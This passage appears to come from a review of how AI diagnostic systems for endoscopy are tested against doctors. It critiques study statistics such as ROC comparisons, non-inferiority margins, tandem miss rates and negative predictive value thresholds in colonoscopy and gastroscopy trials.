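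Non-expert 1 called half of the harmless images cancer, while non-expert 2 missed more than half of the cancers. They may be about equally good at telling cancer from harmless tissue and differ mainly in how readily they suspect cancer. On an ROC plot, such doctors are at different points on similar curves. These curves bow upwards, so the average of several points on a curve falls below it.

The size of this effect depends on the shape of the curve. On the standard textbook curve, four of the five non-experts would have a sensitivity of 80% or more if they adjusted their threshold to reach the average specificity of 76.8%. The fifth, non-expert 3, would do as badly as the "average" doctor. An AI with 75% sensitivity at that specificity would therefore be more sensitive than the average but less sensitive than four of the five non-experts.

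In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) found the same problem in several well-known studies outside endoscopy. In one, the average result of 22 dermatologists fell below the ROC curve of an AI for skin cancer, which suggested that the AI was better. Only four of the 22 were worse than that average. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary curve through the dermatologists' results, using methods developed for pooling separate studies. The area under this curve was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the AI.

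Most of the doctors' results had to be read off published graphs, and a summary curve also covers thresholds that no doctor used, so its area depends partly on the assumed shape. It's safer to start with a plot that shows each doctor as a separate point, along with the AI's full curve and the operating point its developers chose. If a doctor's point lies above the curve, the doctor had higher sensitivity than the AI could have reached at the same specificity. If the point lies below the curve, the AI could have done better than the doctor at some threshold, though not necessarily at the one it used.

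The claim that an AI is "better than the average expert" also leaves out how many experts did better than the AI. If experts average 75% accuracy with a standard deviation of 8 points, about one in four will beat an AI that scores 80%. Patients of those experts would gain nothing if the AI's judgement replaced their doctor's.

### COMET and early colorectal cancer

*Optical Diagnosis of Early Colorectal Carcinoma* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a CADx system called COMET and 78 endoscopists on the same 50 videos of bowel lesions. The published percentages imply that 14 of the lesions were cancers. The AI and the doctors were at clearly different operating points.

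| | AI (95% interval) | Mean of 78 endoscopists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78.6%, or 11 of 14 (48.8% to 94.3%) | 89.2% (87.2% to 90.9%) |
| Specificity | 83.3%, or 30 of 36 (66.5% to 93.0%) | 68.2% (66.4% to 69.9%) |
| Accuracy | 82.0%, or 41 of 50 (68.1% to 91.0%) | 74.1% (72.7% to 75.4%) |

The AI was more accurate overall because most of the lesions were not cancer. Among 100 lesions with the same proportion of cancers, it would miss about three more cancers than the average endoscopist and raise about 11 fewer false alarms. That is better only if one missed cancer does less harm than about 3.7 false alarms. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which few doctors would do. A missed cancer may lead doctors to remove the lesion by the wrong method, while a false alarm may lead to a bigger procedure than the patient needed.

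A fairer comparison would lower the AI's threshold and report its specificity at the doctors' sensitivity of about 89%.

The doctors' intervals are much too narrow for a claim about endoscopists and cancers in general. Their interval for sensitivity is as narrow as 1,092 independent answers (78 doctors × 14 cancers) would give, but the answers concern only 14 cancers. If the share of doctors who recognised each cancer varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of cancers alone would add a standard error of 5.3 points. The AI's intervals do reflect the small number of videos, and they include the doctors' mean on all three measures. Adding 50 cancers would reduce the uncertainty much more than adding 78 endoscopists, which would hardly change it.

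*Optical diagnosis of early colorectal carcinoma* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), an interim abstract on the first 50 endoscopists, gives intervals that appear to come from the spread of the doctors' scores. They imply standard deviations of about 8 points for accuracy, 7 for sensitivity and 12 for specificity. Some of that spread is due to chance, since each doctor saw only 50 videos. The abstract described the AI's sensitivity (80.0%) as similar to the doctors' (85.8%), while the final paper describes it as lower. The AI missed two cancers in the interim results and three in the final ones.

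### Margins, sample size and thresholds

A claim that AI is as good as doctors needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest deficit in accuracy that would be clinically acceptable. Investigators should set this margin before they see the data. *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* compared a CADx system with ten experts on 513 polyps and called their accuracy comparable. The odds ratio was 1.211, with an interval from 0.766 to 1.915. If the experts were right 80% of the time, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 88%, so the result doesn't rule out a five-point deficit.

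Mizutani, Tsuji and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists*, tested whether AI helps Japanese experts find early cancers and adenomas in stomach images. They wanted to show that it raises sensitivity without harming specificity, and they did set a margin for specificity, allowing the log odds ratio to fall to −0.25 (an odds ratio of 0.78). The polyp study, with a lower limit of 0.766, would have narrowly failed that test.

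The margin is an odds ratio, which means little to most doctors, and the fall in percentage points that it allows depends on the starting specificity. It allows a fall of 3.0 points from the 87.3% that the team expected, 2.3 points from the 90.8% that the team observed, and 6.2 points from 50%. A margin for a clinical claim should also be in a unit relevant to care, such as unnecessary biopsies per examination rather than false alarms per image.

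Once investigators have set a margin or a target difference, they need enough readers as well as enough cases. Hillis and Schartz work through a planned comparison of two types of MRI scan, using results from five radiologists and 114 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, the study would need 213 cases with five readers, 170 with six, or 134 with eight. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. If the conclusion had to apply only to the five readers in the study, 126 cases would be enough.

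Non-inferiority studies aren't necessarily smaller. In the same example, a margin of 0.03 requires the same sample sizes if the new method is truly better by 0.02. If the two methods are equal, the true difference is only 0.03 from the non-inferiority limit, so the study needs larger samples to make the standard error 40% smaller.

The study also needs enough cases to measure the AI's own performance. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 diseased cases, which should come from different patients. The FDA asks developers to justify both sample sizes and to fix the scoring rules and the algorithm before testing.

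The threshold is part of the algorithm. Investigators can choose it on separate images, or write down a rule such as "the threshold that gave 90% specificity in the validation set". Mizutani and colleagues used a preset confidence threshold of 0.3. Yao and colleagues had their AI diagnose cancer when it marked at least 5% of the view. They set that value "experimentally", without saying which images they used. If they used the test images, that choice contributed to the near-perfect scores. Moving the threshold afterwards to match the doctors' specificity is still useful, as long as investigators label the result exploratory.

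### Three readers and 69 duodenal tumours

In a small study, *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence classifier for histologic grading*, Yamamoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to separate high-grade from low-grade tumours in the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel, and compared it with three readers. Doctors can remove a low-grade tumour with a simple wire loop, or sometimes leave it, but a high-grade tumour calls for removal with electric current, which is more likely to cause bleeding or a hole in the bowel.

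The test cases are a strength of the study because the 69 lesions came from three hospitals that had supplied no training images, and pathologists had examined each lesion after removal. Three board-certified endoscopists graded the same lesions. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | High-grade tumours identified, of 38 | Low-grade tumours identified, of 31 |
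|---|---|---|
| AI | 35 (92.1%) | 19 (61.3%) |
| Doctor A | 24 (63.2%) | 17 (54.8%) |
| Doctor B | 21 (55.3%) | 24 (77.4%) |
| Doctor C | 18 (47.4%) | 22 (71.0%) |
| Panel (median of the three scores) | 19 (50.0%) | 21 (67.7%) |

The AI did better than doctor A on both measures. It found 14 more high-grade tumours than doctor B but wrongly upgraded five more low-grade ones. The main comparison is with the panel, which was right on 40 of the 69 lesions. The panel did no better than the weakest of the three doctors, so using it as the comparator made the AI's lead larger.

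The AI sent 12 of the 31 low-grade tumours towards the riskier kind of removal. With so few tumours, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 44% to 76%, so the long-run share of low-grade tumours it would send that way could be anywhere from a quarter to more than half.

Specificity did not differ significantly between the AI and the panel (McNemar's test, P = 0.581). A common variant of the test gives this P value if only the AI was right on five low-grade tumours and only the panel was right on seven. If so, the two disagreed on twelve low-grade tumours, which is far too few to show that they are equally specific.

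The difference in sensitivity was significant, and it remains so after a rough allowance for which doctors were chosen. The three doctors' sensitivities have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so their mean of 55.3% has a standard error of 4.6. With only three readers, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual two, which gives 36% to 75%. The AI's 92.1% is well above that range, and the lower end of its own interval, about 79%, is also above it.

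However, the doctors had to grade the tumours with a fixed scoring system. They gave each tumour 0 to 2 points each for size, colour, shape and nodularity, and a total of three or more counted as high-grade. The study therefore compares the AI with this scoring system at a single cut-off. Since totals range from 0 to 8, the team could have plotted an ROC curve for each doctor and compared sensitivities at the AI's specificity.

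Agreement between the three doctors was very low, with a kappa of 0.166, even though size was one of the four items. Yamamoto and colleagues take this to suggest that AI can give more reproducible judgements. But the AI's answers also varied with the photographs used, as it identified 33 of the high-grade tumours from the single best image of each and 35 from a majority vote over all the images. Testing reproducibility would require a second set of photographs of the same tumours.

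### From 21,281 stills to one odds ratio

Mizutani and colleagues used a much larger panel, with 14 experts and 12 non-experts, and chose their primary comparison in advance. Most of the remaining doubts concern the images, the scoring and the reporting of results.

The team extracted 21,281 stills from gastroscopy videos recorded at six hospitals and used 500 of them, 150 of which showed a lesion. They removed blurred, badly angled and dirty images, along with advanced cancers and images that cut off part of a lesion. Three senior endoscopists decided which images showed a neoplastic lesion, using the original videos as an aid, and the team dropped 54 images on which the three disagreed. The reference standard did not include pathology, so a sensitivity of 66.4% means that the expert readers marked about two-thirds of the lesions that all three endoscopists had recognised with the help of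 the videos.

Readers had to draw a box around each lesion. A box counted as correct if its Dice coefficient with the reference box was at least 0.3. This coefficient is twice the area the two boxes share, divided by the sum of their areas. A box three times too wide and three times too tall scores only 0.2, so a doctor could spot a cancer and still be marked wrong. The AI had been trained to draw such boxes, which endoscopists don't do at work. Doctors who saw the AI's box could copy it, so some of their improvement may come from drawing better boxes rather than from better detection.

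With AI, the experts' sensitivity rose from 66.4% to 83.5% and their specificity from 90.8% to 92.9%. The odds ratio for specificity was 1.33 (confidence interval 1.12 to 1.57), well above the noninferiority margin of 0.78. Practice may account for some of these gains, because all the doctors read without AI first.

The paper's table gives two different sensitivities for the same experts working without AI. The comparison with the AI alone lists 91.4% for the AI and 43.7% for the experts, but elsewhere in the table the experts have 66.4%. The 66.4% comes from counting correct answers. The researchers got the 43.7% by applying a mixed model's odds ratio of 0.073 to the AI's result. The AI's odds of being right are 91.4/8.6, or 10.6. Multiplying by 0.073 gives 0.78, which corresponds to 43.7%.

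Simple counts give an odds ratio of about 0.19. The model's value is very different, probably because it is a conditional odds ratio, which compares the AI with a doctor on images of the same difficulty. A marginal odds ratio compares their overall success rates. The two ratios differ whenever difficulty varies, even if the model is correct. In an invented example that illustrates this, half of the lesions are easy and half are hard, and the AI's odds of success are ten times the doctor's on both.

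| | Doctor | AI | Odds ratio, AI against doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy lesions | 90.0% | 98.9% | 10 |
| Hard lesions | 20.0% | 71.4% | 10 |
| All lesions | 55.0% | 85.2% | 4.7 |

The conditional odds ratio is 10 and the marginal one is 4.7. Dividing the odds for the AI's overall sensitivity of 85.2% by 10 wrongly implies that the doctor finds 36% of lesions, when the true figure is 55%. The same mistake would explain the 43.7%. The experts were actually 25 points behind the AI, not 48. That gap is still large, and the comparison is unusually fair because the specificities were almost the same (90.3% for the AI and 90.8% for the experts).

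The experts' 83.5% sensitivity with AI has the same problem. It comes from applying the model's odds ratio of 2.56 to their unaided sensitivity of 66.4%, not from a direct count. The paper doesn't state the model's random effects, so the exact correction is uncertain. If the conditional and marginal values differ in the same proportion on the log scale as they do for the AI alone, the marginal odds ratio is about 1.8 and the aided sensitivity is about 78%. The gain would then be about 12 percentage points instead of 17.

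The paper's counts of disagreement support a lower figure. The AI flagged an image that the doctor called negative in 1,258 decisions, and the doctor flagged an image that the AI called negative in 514. The paper describes these as 28.0% of the doctors' negative diagnoses and 6.0% of their positive ones. But the percentages fit the study's 13,000 decisions (26 doctors and 500 images) and its mix of cases only if they are shares of the AI's positive and negative results. In that case, the AI flagged 173 images and the doctors made 3,754 positive calls.

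The paper's derived results for all 26 doctors with AI are 81.7% sensitivity and 91.5% specificity, which would require about 3,960 positive calls. If the disagreements come from the aided session, as the discussion suggests, and the specificity is right, the doctors' aided sensitivity was at most about 76%. The correction used for the experts also gives 76% for the whole group. A table of each doctor's correct answers with and without AI would have made these estimates unnecessary and shown how many of the 14 experts improved.

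## Moving from stored images to live procedures

In most of the studies described so far, doctors and AI systems judged stored images. During a live procedure, the endoscopist captures images while searching, cleaning and making decisions, and the AI receives whatever the camera shows. Measuring how well the AI performs under these conditions requires several kinds of study.

### Prospective studies and live studies

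A study is retrospective if its cases already existed when the researchers wrote the protocol, and prospective if they wrote the protocol first. Both kinds include studies that ran the AI during the procedure and studies that ran it later on a recording, so readers cannot tell which was done from the word "prospective" in an abstract.

| | AI ran on stored images | AI ran during the procedure |
|---|---|---|
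| Cases came first | Mizutani and colleagues' 500 stills | Yasuda and colleagues' review of routine gastroscopies |
| Protocol came first | *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* | The Montreal trial of autonomous AI |

*A novel AI device* registered its hypotheses and analysis before gathering any data, which makes it harder to pick flattering cases or outcomes. But the AI and the 21 endoscopists judged recordings, so no reader's diagnosis could affect a patient.

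Yasuda and colleagues used their AI during real examinations but collected the results afterwards. Doctors found gastric cancer in 5 of 105 patients examined with the AI and in 11 of 600 examined without it over the same months (P = 0.07). Nurses had assigned patients to machines as part of ordinary scheduling, so the groups may have differed, and there were too few cancers to show whether the AI helped.

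### From new recordings to a randomised trial

The cheapest step beyond an archive is to record complete examinations under a fixed protocol and run the AI on them later. The next step is a silent trial, which *AI as an intervention* describes as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. A silent trial shows how well the AI works with the hospital's own equipment and patients, and how often it produces no result, at no risk to anyone. It can't show how doctors react to the output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and inconsistent use of the term, so it's worth checking what the doctors in such a study could see.

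After that, researchers can show the AI's output to doctors and record what they do with it. If every doctor uses the AI, there is no comparison group, so the last step is to randomise patients to examinations with or without it.

*Computer-aided diagnosis for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, known as the POLAR study, reports a silent trial in which 20 endoscopists from eight hospitals diagnosed 423 diminutive polyps (5 mm or smaller) without seeing the AI's answers. The AI was right on 79.4% and the endoscopists on 83.0% (P = 0.10). The paper calls these accuracies comparable, but the 95% interval for the difference, estimated from the P value, runs from roughly 7.5 points in the endoscopists' favour to 0.4 in the AI's. The trial was designed to detect only a difference of 10 points or more.

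The endoscopist had to take a still photograph of the polyp under filtered light for the AI to diagnose it. The AI was right more often on photographs taken by the ten endoscopists who were themselves best at optical diagnosis. Its accuracy therefore depends on the endoscopist even when nobody sees its output.

### What changes during the procedure

In live procedures, images are worse than selected ones and doctors decide quickly. Koh, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy*, reviewed 808 recorded colonoscopies from a Singapore hospital where doctors used GI Genius, a commercial system made by Medtronic. The system labels each polyp "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction". It gave no prediction for 168 of 820 lesions (20.5%), commonly because of leftover stool, a moving picture or too little time before the doctor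 removed the polyp. Endoscopists removed nine polyps before the system had produced any label, and eight were adenomas.

The system also gave "no prediction" for all 16 cancers in the study. Its developers had not trained it to recognise cancers, and the endoscopists spotted and sampled all 16. However, the researchers left these cancers, the most dangerous lesions in the study, out of the published accuracy figures.

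The label can also change as the camera moves. In *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, a GI Genius study from Como, Italy, the researchers recorded whichever label was most consistent over at least 30 seconds. Busy doctors may not watch every tiny polyp for that long.

The AI may also change where the doctor looks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* (2026), an ethnographic study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, treats the software as part of how the doctor looks. A box on the screen may lead a doctor to slow down and wash an area, or to search less carefully where no box appears. A recording can't show either effect because the camera's path is already fixed, and the AI can mark only what the original doctor filmed.

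### Estimating what everyone missed

In a live search for polyps, as in the 24-hospital gastroscopy trial, researchers cannot calculate sensitivity directly because they do not know how many lesions there are to find.

One substitute is a tandem examination, in which the patient has two colonoscopies back to back. The doctor removes the polyps found on the first pass, and anything found on the second counts as missed. The adenoma miss rate is the number of adenomas found on the second pass divided by the total found on both passes. In a randomised tandem trial, patients are randomly assigned to have the AI on during the first pass or the second.

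Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas, a standard examination finds 70% of those present, and one with AI finds 80%.

| | First pass | Second pass | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then standard | 80 | 14 | 14 of 94 (15%) | 20% |
| Standard first, then AI | 70 | 24 | 24 of 94 (26%) | 30% |

Both measured miss rates are too low because six adenomas are missed on both passes. The AI appears to cut misses by 42%, rather than the true 33%, because it also does the second pass in the standard-first group. In practice, the measured rates may be further off, because adenomas missed on the first pass are probably harder to find than average, and some sit behind folds where neither pass will find them.

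Results from real tandem trials vary widely. The review *Third Eye?* gives the figures for trials by Wang and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues. The Wallace trial examined 230 people at eight hospitals and clinics in three countries, according to The ASCO Post's *AI May Reduce Miss Rate of Precancerous Polyps During Colorectal Cancer Screening*. The trial by Yamaguchi and colleagues, listed in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, tested trainees who had done at most 20 colonoscopies. *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System* tested experts, and the table shows its result for screening patients.

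| Trial | Miss rate with AI | Miss rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| Wallace and colleagues | 15.5% | 32.4% |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| PolyDeep | 20.4% | 14.9% |

The PolyDeep difference could be due to chance (P = 0.2). AI helped in the trials where unaided doctors missed a third or more of the adenomas, but not where they missed 15%. That fits the idea that good endoscopists have less to gain from AI, although a careless second pass would also make the measured miss rate low.

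Endoscopists in these trials know whether the AI is on. In a US trial of 232 patients by Glissen Brown and colleagues, described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Colorectal Cancer*, the same endoscopist did both passes. An endoscopist who knows that a second pass with AI is coming may search less carefully the first time, which would raise the miss rate without AI.

Testing methods in a fixed order can favour the one used last. In *Complementary Roles of Artificial Intelligence and Disease-Specific Optical Diagnosis* (2026), doctors examined people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, under white light, then under linked-colour imaging, and finally with AI. They left every lesion in place until the end. The researchers acknowledge that lesions already seen are easier to recognise again, but argue that the algorithm itself generated the marks in the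 final examination. However, the endoscopist controlling the camera already knew where the lesions were and may have kept them in view for longer.

Most trials examine each patient once and compare detection rates, such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR). The ADR is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient. Randomisation makes the first factor about equal in both groups, so it cancels when one rate is divided by the other. In a 2022 trial by Repici and colleagues, also listed in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, the ADR was 53.3% with AI and 44.5% without. Doctors with AI were therefore about 20% more likely to find an adenoma in a patient who had one, regardless of how many patients did.

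If at least 53.3% of patients had an adenoma, then, allowing for chance, the unaided doctors found one in at most 83% of those patients (44.5/53.3). The trial can't show how far below 83% their sensitivity was.

A colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR) as much as one that finds five large ones. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI increased the number of adenomas found but apparently not the number of advanced lesions.

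*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* points out that the first pass of a randomised tandem trial also gives an ordinary adenoma detection rate (ADR). But Lee, Jeyalingam and colleagues (2023), in *Tandem Study Design Is Less Likely to Demonstrate Improved Adenoma Detection Rate*, found that tandem trials showed a gain in ADR less often than trials with one examination per patient. This may be because tandem trials are smaller, or because doctors try harder when a second examination will reveal what they missed.

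### The 90% threshold for leaving a polyp in place

Optical diagnosis is easier to test live than detection. The doctor diagnoses a polyp, removes it and sends it to the pathologist, so nearly every diagnosis gets checked.

The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy set the best-known standard. Before doctors use a device to decide which diminutive polyps to leave in the rectosigmoid (the last stretch of the bowel), the device should have a negative predictive value (NPV) for adenoma of at least 90%, meaning that no more than one in ten of the polyps left behind is an adenoma. The society tolerates that many errors because cancer in such small polyps is very rare.

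NPV depends on how common adenomas are, so the table gives the share of polyps that were adenomas alongside the live results for small rectosigmoid polyps. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish study from June 2026, reports its own result and cites the NPVs from Hassan and colleagues' earlier study and Barua and colleagues' trial. The Singapore figures include larger polyps, and POLAR and Barua and colleagues counted neoplastic polyps rather than only adenomas. The shares come from each study's counts or, for Hassan and colleagues, from the study's published accuracy.

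| Study and who made the diagnosis | Share adenomas or neoplastic | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues, GI Genius alone | 11% | 97.6% |
| Barua and colleagues, doctors with EndoBRAIN | 40% | 92.8% |
| Koh and colleagues, GI Genius alone | 56% | 80.3% |
| Danish study, GI Genius alone | 63% | 74% |
| POLAR, AI alone | 69% | 67% |

Hassan and colleagues found a much higher negative predictive value (NPV) for GI Genius than the Danish study did, almost entirely because a smaller share of the polyps in their study were adenomas. The system had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 93.2% in their study, compared with 93% and 33% in the Danish one. At the Danish prevalence of adenomas, the earlier study's sensitivity and specificity would have given an NPV of 76%. At the earlier study's prevalence of 11%, the Danish figures would have given an NPV of 97%. Calling every polyp in the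 earlier study non-adenomatous would have given an NPV of 89%.

The systems therefore met the threshold only where adenomas were a minority. Adenomas will tend to be the majority of the polyps assessed in hospitals that already leave obviously harmless ones alone. In the Como study, doctors did not use the AI on rectal polyps of 1 to 3 mm that were plainly hyperplastic, and 70% of the remaining polyps in the lower bowel were adenomas. The threshold is hardest to meet on the doubtful polyps, for which a doctor would most want help.

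The European standard of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity depends less directly on prevalence than negative predictive value (NPV) does. Doctors in Barua and colleagues' study met the standard when using AI (90.4% and 85.9%). The AI in Hassan and colleagues' study fell short on sensitivity, and the one in the Danish study fell far short on specificity. An NPV should always be reported with the share of polyps that were adenomas and the number of polyps the system would have left in place. In the Danish study, GI Genius would have left 31 of 184 polyps in place, including eight adenomas.

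### Does live AI improve the doctor's diagnosis?

Barua and colleagues' trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence-Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy* (2022), is the main early test of this. Doctors in Norway, the UK and Japan judged 892 small polyps in 518 patients, with and without a system that analyses extremely magnified images. Sensitivity was 88.4% without AI and 90.4% with it (P = 0.33). The unaided doctors' NPV works out at about 91%, which already met the American threshold. The clearest change was in confidence, with doctors highly confident in 74.2% of their diagnoses without AI and 92.6% with it. Confidence matters because the proposed strategies let doctors skip pathology only when they are confident.

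Two larger studies of everyday practice also found little improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence for Real-Time Prediction of the Histology of Colorectal Polyps*, Rex, Bhavsar-Burke and colleagues (2024) had 49 general endoscopists at six US centres diagnose 2,695 diminutive polyps before and after AI assistance. Sensitivity stayed at about 91%, and specificity rose from 59.5% to 64.7%. With AI, the doctors could have left about 12 more of the 743 rectosigmoid polyps in place.

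*Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 endoscopists and 1,827 diminutive polyps in Montreal. Sensitivity was 85.6% with AI, 83.8% without it, and 76.1% for the AI's output alone. Doctors chose whether to use the AI when it was available, so the two groups of polyps may have differed. Still, the AI's lower sensitivity suggests that doctors overruled many of its mistakes.

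*Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ*, a meta-analysis of studies published up to December 2023, pooled four before-and-after comparisons covering 2,503 small rectosigmoid polyps. There was no statistically significant change with AI in the share of polyps that doctors would have left in place (55.4% before, 58.4% after) or in the share of neoplastic polyps they would have left in place (8.2% before, 7.5% after). The doctors only simulated this decision and removed the polyps anyway, so a wrong answer had no consequences for the patient, much as in a laboratory reader study.

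Trainees might gain more from AI. In *The Augmented Colonoscopy with Computer-Aided polyp Characterization (AC-CADx) study* (2025), trainees used GI Genius during colonoscopies on 225 patients, and experts later watched the recordings without AI. For 223 diminutive rectosigmoid polyps, the negative predictive value was 90.2% for the trainees, 90.3% for the experts and 93.2% for the AI alone.

The paper concludes that trainees with AI met the American threshold. Their point estimate did, but its 95% interval, 85% to 94%, extends below the threshold. The trainees also had two advantages over the experts, AI assistance and control of the camera. No trainee diagnosed polyps without AI, so the study can't show how much of their performance came from the AI.

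### The Montreal trial of AI acting alone

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Djinbachian et al., 2024) reports a trial of 467 patients in which the AI diagnosed 158 diminutive polyps alone and endoscopists diagnosed 179 with its help. MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* gives the sensitivities, specificities and negative predictive values.

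| | AI alone | Endoscopists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Sensitivity | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Specificity | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| NPV | 63.0% | 71.0% |
| Agreement with pathology on the follow-up interval | 91.5% | 82.1% |

The abstract's P value for accuracy, 0.86, matches a one-sided test of whether the AI was worse, so it doesn't show that the AI and the endoscopists were almost identical. An ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.28, and the data are compatible with the AI being anywhere from about 4 percentage points worse to 14 points better.

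Sensitivity and specificity were nearly the same in both groups. The AI's NPV was lower because a larger share of the polyps in its group happened to be adenomas, about 71% against 61%, going by the published figures. Both NPVs are far below the 90% threshold, though that threshold applies only to the rectosigmoid and these figures cover the whole colon. With accuracy this low, neither method could safely replace the pathologist.

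The AI's clearest lead was in assigning the follow-up interval, the time until the patient's next colonoscopy (P = 0.016). Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, suspects this lead is an artefact, because the endoscopists had the option of diagnosing sessile serrated lesions and the AI did not. Nobody can reliably tell these lesions from hyperplastic polyps at this size, so the endoscopists could make a mistake that the AI could not.

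### Five cancers in a transnasal study

Evidence from live stomach procedures is more limited. *Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence for Transnasal Esophagogastroduodenoscopy in Clinical Practice* (Nakao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested a Japanese system during gastroscopy with a thin endoscope passed through the nose. Patients tolerate this method better, but the images are poorer. Endoscopists took 98 biopsies from 87 of the 389 patients. For each lesion, they froze two images, and the AI returned either "consider biopsy" or "low confidence". They took the biopsy regardless of the AI's result.

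| | Cancer | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| AI: consider biopsy | 5 | 61 |
| AI: low confidence | 0 | 32 |

The main result was an NPV of 100%, with a published interval of 84% to 100%. But only five of the 98 lesions were cancer, so calling them all benign would have given an NPV of 95%. Flagging 66 lesions at random would have had a 13% chance of catching all five cancers. The 90% threshold for polyps is also unsuitable for judging this result, because leaving a gastric cancer in place is much worse than leaving a tiny adenoma.

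The endoscopists strongly suspected cancer in three of the five, which gives them a sensitivity of 60%. That understates their ability, since they had already judged that all five needed a biopsy. The AI's sensitivity of 100% covers only lesions that a doctor had found worrying. Nobody knows whether the other 302 patients had cancers that both the endoscopists and the AI missed.

### The same system on recordings and in live use

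*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026), a review, finds that CADx beats non-experts in image-based studies but hasn't significantly improved diagnosis in live studies. Most of that contrast comes from comparing different systems, since few have published results from both settings. GI Genius is the best documented of those few.

| GI Genius alone | Polyps | No prediction | Sensitivity | Specificity |
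|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, *A novel AI device* | 513, any size | 6.2% | 80.7% | 87.3% |
| Live, Como | 480, up to 5 mm | 18.5% | 97.0% | 38.1% |
| Live, Singapore | 781, any size | 20.5% | 89.4% | 61.7% |
| Live, Denmark | 613, up to 5 mm | 12.7% | 96% | 36% |

Specificity was 26 to 51 points lower in live procedures than on recordings, but accuracy fell only from 84.8% to about 80%. Accuracy stayed high because most of the live polyps were adenomas and the AI called most polyps adenomas.

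Poorer live images may explain part of the change but not all of it, because the recordings were complete and unedited, and running the software on them reproduced what the doctors had seen in the procedure room. Part of the change seems to come from a different operating point. On the standard textbook ROC curve, a system with the recorded accuracy would have a specificity of about 55% if its sensitivity rose to 97%. That would account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in specificity in Como, and the rest would come from a poorer ability to tell the polyps apart.

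The Como study attributes its low specificity to leaving out obviously harmless rectal polyps. But in the Danish study, specificity for diminutive polyps was just as low in the rest of the colon (31 of 83, or 37%), where that practice doesn't apply. Sessile serrated lesions don't explain the low specificity either. The Danish researchers counted those without dysplasia as non-adenomas. Of those the AI classified, it labelled 59% correctly, compared with 25% of the other non-adenomas.

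Pathologists may have missed some adenomas and reported them as normal tissue. But even if every Danish polyp reported as normal was really an adenoma that the AI had recognised, specificity would rise only to about 43%.

The remaining possible explanations are differences in software version, endoscopes, patients and how each team chose one label from a changing display. No study has separated their effects. Running the current version of GI Genius on the original recordings would show how much of the change came from the software.

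## Testing outside expert centres

A live trial shows how an AI system performs with the patients, equipment and doctors of the participating hospitals, which are often unusual. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* that most randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy took place in academic settings, while private practices do most of Germany's screening colonoscopies.

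### How hospitals differ

Referral centres examine patients whom other doctors already suspect of having disease or consider at high risk, so disease is common there. The lesions they see are an unusual mix of advanced cancers and subtle early ones that smaller hospitals have sent on for removal. Community hospitals and screening clinics examine mostly healthy people, and most of the lesions they find are small.

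Two trials published in 2026 show other differences. CADLY2 took place in nine European centres for hereditary cancer, and Lux and colleagues' trial in five German private practices. Doctors in the expert centres spent an average of about 15 minutes withdrawing the endoscope, the phase in which they search the bowel, compared with a median of about 7.5 minutes in the practices. The practices also used four models of image processor from three manufacturers, so the pictures the AI received probably differed in colour and sharpness.

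Outside large centres, the endoscopist may not be a gastroenterologist. In the rural American hospital described in *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, a family physician and two general surgeons did the colonoscopies. Pathologists' diagnoses also vary. In the 24-hospital gastroscopy trial, expert pathologists overturned most of the local diagnoses of low-grade neoplasia. An AI's accuracy can therefore appear to change between hospitals when only the pathologists differ.

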